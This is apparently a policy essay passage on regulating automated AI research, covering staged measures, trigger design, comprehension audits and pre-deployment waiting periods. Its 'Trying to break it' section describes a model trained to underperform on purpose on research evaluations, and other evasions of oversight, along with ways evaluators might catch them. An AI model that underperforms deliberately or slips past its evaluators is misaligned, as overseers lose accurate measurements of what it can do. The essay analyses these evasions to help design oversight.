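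Some think restriction is the greater danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power for later administrations. It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI, the US government's testing body, a few weeks before release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad.

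The June order gives this position some support, since the government used a law about exports to switch off a product for Americans. The Center for American Progress wants more regulation but shares the worry about political abuse. It imagines a president giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. But voluntary cooperation did not prevent the order. CAISI had been testing Anthropic's models on a voluntary basis for nearly two years, and officials improvised because no statute defined when the government could block a model.

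## Choosing measures in stages, with triggers

A government can avoid improvising again by sorting its possible measures into three stages, according to how sure it needs to be before using them. Triggers determine when it moves from one stage to the next. A trigger is an observable event or measured level, set in advance, at which an agreed measure takes effect.

### Matching measures to confidence

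| Stage | Typical measures | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Take now | Technical staff, incident reporting, better security, stronger public services | None about timelines, because the measures are useful anyway |
| Prepare, but hold | Powers that a law creates but doesn't yet switch on, tests, contracts with evaluators, rehearsals | A modest chance that the forecast is right |
| Hold for strong evidence | Long waiting periods, limits on computing power for research, licences, a pause | A crossed trigger that an outsider has confirmed |

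Governments should start now with no-regret measures, which are worth taking whether or not the claim proves true. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry, universities and national security bodies discussed such measures at the US Capitol. They disagreed about when AGI might arrive, and some doubted that the term meant much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists six options from the meeting. The US government could define the AI capabilities that matter for security and the signs that they are close, build its own capacity to test models, and rehearse emergencies. It could also set up a regular channel for developers to report incidents, create a coordinating centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, and plan more closely with allies.

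Participants did not necessarily endorse any of the six options. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, co-hosted and funded the meeting, so the list is limited evidence of a wider consensus. But officials can judge each option separately, and most of the options would also help against ordinary cyberattacks.

The federation gives no costs. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a staff of 184 and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US testing body. It also wants the government to write security guidelines for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to spend more on defences against cyberattacks and disease. Governments could add more ordinary improvements, such as benefits offices that can handle a sudden rise in claims.

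"No-regret" measures can still have drawbacks. The federation suggests that companies should be able to report incidents without fear of "unclear or punitive responses", but this protection could shelter a negligent company. A government could promise not to punish anyone for reporting an incident, while keeping the right to punish the conduct that caused it.

Second-stage measures are much less burdensome to prepare than to use, like the swine flu vaccine, which officials could have made and stored. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines now for a sudden acceleration in AI, including the level of risk at which developers should move researchers and chips from automated research to safety work or to customers. It says today's automation does not yet justify carrying them out. A legislature could go further and pass the necessary powers in advance, to take effect only when a trigger is met, so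 that it wouldn't have to write a law in four days.

The third stage would cost a lot if the forecast were wrong. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would make developers spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A government should want much better evidence than a developer's forecast before imposing such a rule.

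Triggers can also help people who disagree about the forecast agree on a policy. A sceptic who thinks AI will never do most AI research has little to lose by agreeing to a measure that takes effect only if it does. But the sceptic may reasonably fear that a bad measurement will set off the trigger, or that a later government will lower the threshold, so agreement also depends on how the trigger is worded.

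### Writing a trigger

A usable trigger specifies what to observe, what level counts, who measures it, what action follows, how the government reverses that action, and when the rule lapses. Many proposals lack several of these elements. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill from June 2026, would require reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, according to IFP. The bill identifies what to observe, but a company's lawyers would have to decide how much acceleration is material. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes four safeguards for when AI agents "significantly" automate or accelerate AI development, which would likewise require a judgment about how much is significant.

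The draft below covers automated AI research. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Observable | **Speed:** how often the developer halves the computing power it needs to reach a fixed test score, compared with its own average in 2024 and 2025. **Independence:** how many of 40 unfamiliar research projects its best internal model completes without human ideas or repairs. Each project would take a skilled person a month |
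| Level | At least three times the earlier speed, and at least 20 of the 40 projects. Reaching only one of these levels counts as a warning |
| Who measures | An evaluator whom the government appoints and pays from a levy on developers. It measures every three months, and before the developer uses any new frontier model for research |
| What follows | After a warning, monthly measurements. After both levels, a 60-day wait following the training of each new frontier model, during which the developer may test the model and use it for safety research but not to improve other models' capabilities |
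| Reversal | The wait ends after two measurements in a row below 2.5 times the earlier speed, or below 15 projects. The developer may appeal to a court, which must rule within 30 days |
| Lapse | The rule expires on 31 December 2029 unless the legislature renews it |

Suppose a developer used to halve the computing power it needed once a year. It would reach the speed level by halving it three times in a year, an eightfold gain in efficiency. A fivefold gain would fall short, because it is only about 2.3 times the old speed.

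The draft uses two observables because either alone could mislead. A human idea can make research much faster, as reasoning models apparently did, without any sign that AI is taking over the research. A model might also complete the projects but be too expensive to speed anything up. Requiring both observables makes false alarms less likely but makes it more likely that a real change will be missed, so the draft treats one alone as a warning. The levels for lifting the restriction are lower than those for imposing it, so that small changes don't keep switching it on and off.

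### Trying to break it

A developer that wanted to avoid the wait could train its model to do badly on research projects. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. A developer could also describe a finished model as still in training, or have a partner company do the research, so the law would have to cover saved versions of unfinished models and contractors too.

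Measurement error is harder to remove. A model that would complete 40% of such projects in the long run has about a 13% chance of completing at least 20 in a sample of 40. The evaluator could require the model to pass again on 40 new projects, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to under 2%. But a model whose true rate is 60% would then fail to set off the trigger about 14% of the time, instead of 7%. A legislature that fears a missed alarm more than a needless two-month wait should prefer the single test.

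The speed measure has a similar weakness. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration fell above or below two, depending on the method. If the trigger had been set at two, the company and the government could each have picked a method that gave the answer they wanted. The law should specify the method as well as the number.

The most dangerous failure would be for a company to cross a threshold without anyone outside knowing. If the evaluator came only every three months, a new model could start work the day after a visit. If it tripled the speed of research, the company could make nine months' progress before the next visit. The draft therefore requires a measurement before a new model does any research, but this depends on the company disclosing that it has one. An evaluator inside the company could check by monitoring its chip use, since training a frontier model takes far too many chips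 to overlook. Protected whistleblowers would provide another check.

If a measurement is missed, its threshold should count as crossed until someone takes the measurement. OpenAI's testing proposal doesn't treat missed deadlines this way. The government would have to give its evaluators enough staff, or companies would face the consequences of its delays.

### Figures without limits

Nobody has a good reason for setting the trigger at three times the earlier speed rather than two or five. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far they have automated their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. The closest thing to such a level is probably the factor of two in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic estimated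 that speed-up itself.

Reluctance may not be the only reason for the gap. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, of whom 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line. One argued that the more concrete the line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. The draft trigger has this problem. A company could be in serious danger of losing control after completing 19 of 40 projects, or be quite safe after completing 25.

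Bodkin and colleagues propose a different test, which checks whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. An auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies the code and records. The auditor then calls in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to an oral thesis defence. They have to explain the design, what they tried and why, and what they found, without using AI to produce the answers. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can.

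The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution and hold back any system that depends on it, even from internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. The same hold applies if the meeting doesn't happen in time. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw affected systems.

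This has an advantage over a speed limit, since a company could go as fast as it liked as long as its people kept up. There are signs that they are struggling to. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In a study of public AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes that showed traces of AI, and to 46% for the others. But reviewers might have had less to object to, and public projects may differ from the companies' private work.

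Auditing a random sample costs less than auditing every contribution. If people fail to understand a quarter of a company's contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. But finding a failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to almost 30%, so a government could use it to justify a closer look but not an expensive restriction.

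No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature. Auditors would need to be as expert as the researchers they question, and few such people work outside the companies. A team might also fully understand a dangerous project, in which case passing the audit would show that people were still in charge but not that they were right to continue. Governments could reasonably pay for a pilot now and, if it works, count a failed audit as another warning sign in the draft trigger.

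### A wait before the next model

The restriction in the draft resembles a law that Dario Amodei proposed in November, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build better ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026). Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

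Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

The wait gains so little time because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a team that spends 60 days with the old one does what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so it loses ten days. The loss recurs with every generation, and it grows if each model speeds up research more than the last. The estimates of 126 and 37 days depend on many uncertain modelling assumptions, but the same reasoning would hold in most other models of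 AI progress.

A waiting period also gives people time to test a model before it starts changing its successors. Fourteen days is about long enough to run an existing evaluation, but not to fix a serious fault and check that the fix worked.

An outsider could verify part of the wait fairly easily. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each model, a short code calculated from the exact weights. Changing any weight would change the hash, and the hash doesn't reveal the weights. The auditor could later hash a model in use at the company and look up when the developer filed that hash. The proposal starts with a ten-day wait that could rise to 90 days, penalises developers that wrongly claim a model is exempt, and lets the auditor approve early use of one named model in an emergency.

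But hashes can't show what a model was doing. Anthropic's promise covers only research meant to improve future models' capabilities, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. So an auditor would have to read records of the model's activity and make debatable judgements about which research the promise covers.

Many people who worry about AI think the 14-day wait is far too short. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, the waits would total only 84 days. The AI Futures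 Project suggests letting models do AI research only about nine months after they finish training, so that the public would normally get a model before it began work on its successors.

Others object that any such delay does harm. IFP, which supports preparing for one, warns that slower progress at the frontier could postpone economic growth and new medicines. A company that waited alone would also lose ground to its competitors, which is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises. A more serious objection is that China could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, so a delay of 126 days could use up all of a four-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. The project thinks they probably wouldn't, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch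 up even if American companies stopped completely.

A 14-day wait is a small enough burden to be worth trying, mainly because the trial could show whether auditors can check compliance at all. A 60-day wait is better suited to the second stage, written into law and tied to a trigger. A nine-month wait would need even stronger evidence, though it has the advantage of slowing research least if sceptics are right that new models hardly speed it up.

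### What governments have agreed

No national trigger would bind developers abroad. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

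The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The list that day did not include the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, or Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea. The statement remained open to other leaders.

The Call leaves most of the trigger undefined, since it doesn't specify which capabilities count, at what level, or who would measure them. The trigger would lead to a meeting, and the leaders did not say what states would do afterward. The phrase "explore creating" also doesn't commit anyone to creating anything.

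On 9 November, the Élysée issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement as groundwork. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to building a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Without one, states that measure a capability differently could not agree that it had crossed a threshold. The participants have yet to build the framework, and the threshold levels would have to be set later.

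The Future of Life Institute wanted more than the September Call offered. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) called for limits now, to last until research has made the practice safe. He warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return for cooperation. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

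IFP makes a similar recommendation about verification, although it doesn't think limits are justified yet. A government can enforce a rule on its own companies with inspectors and the threat of prosecution. In an international agreement, the US and China would each want proof of compliance that didn't depend on the other's word, and the technology to provide it isn't ready. Developing it could take years, so governments that might want an international trigger should start funding the work now.
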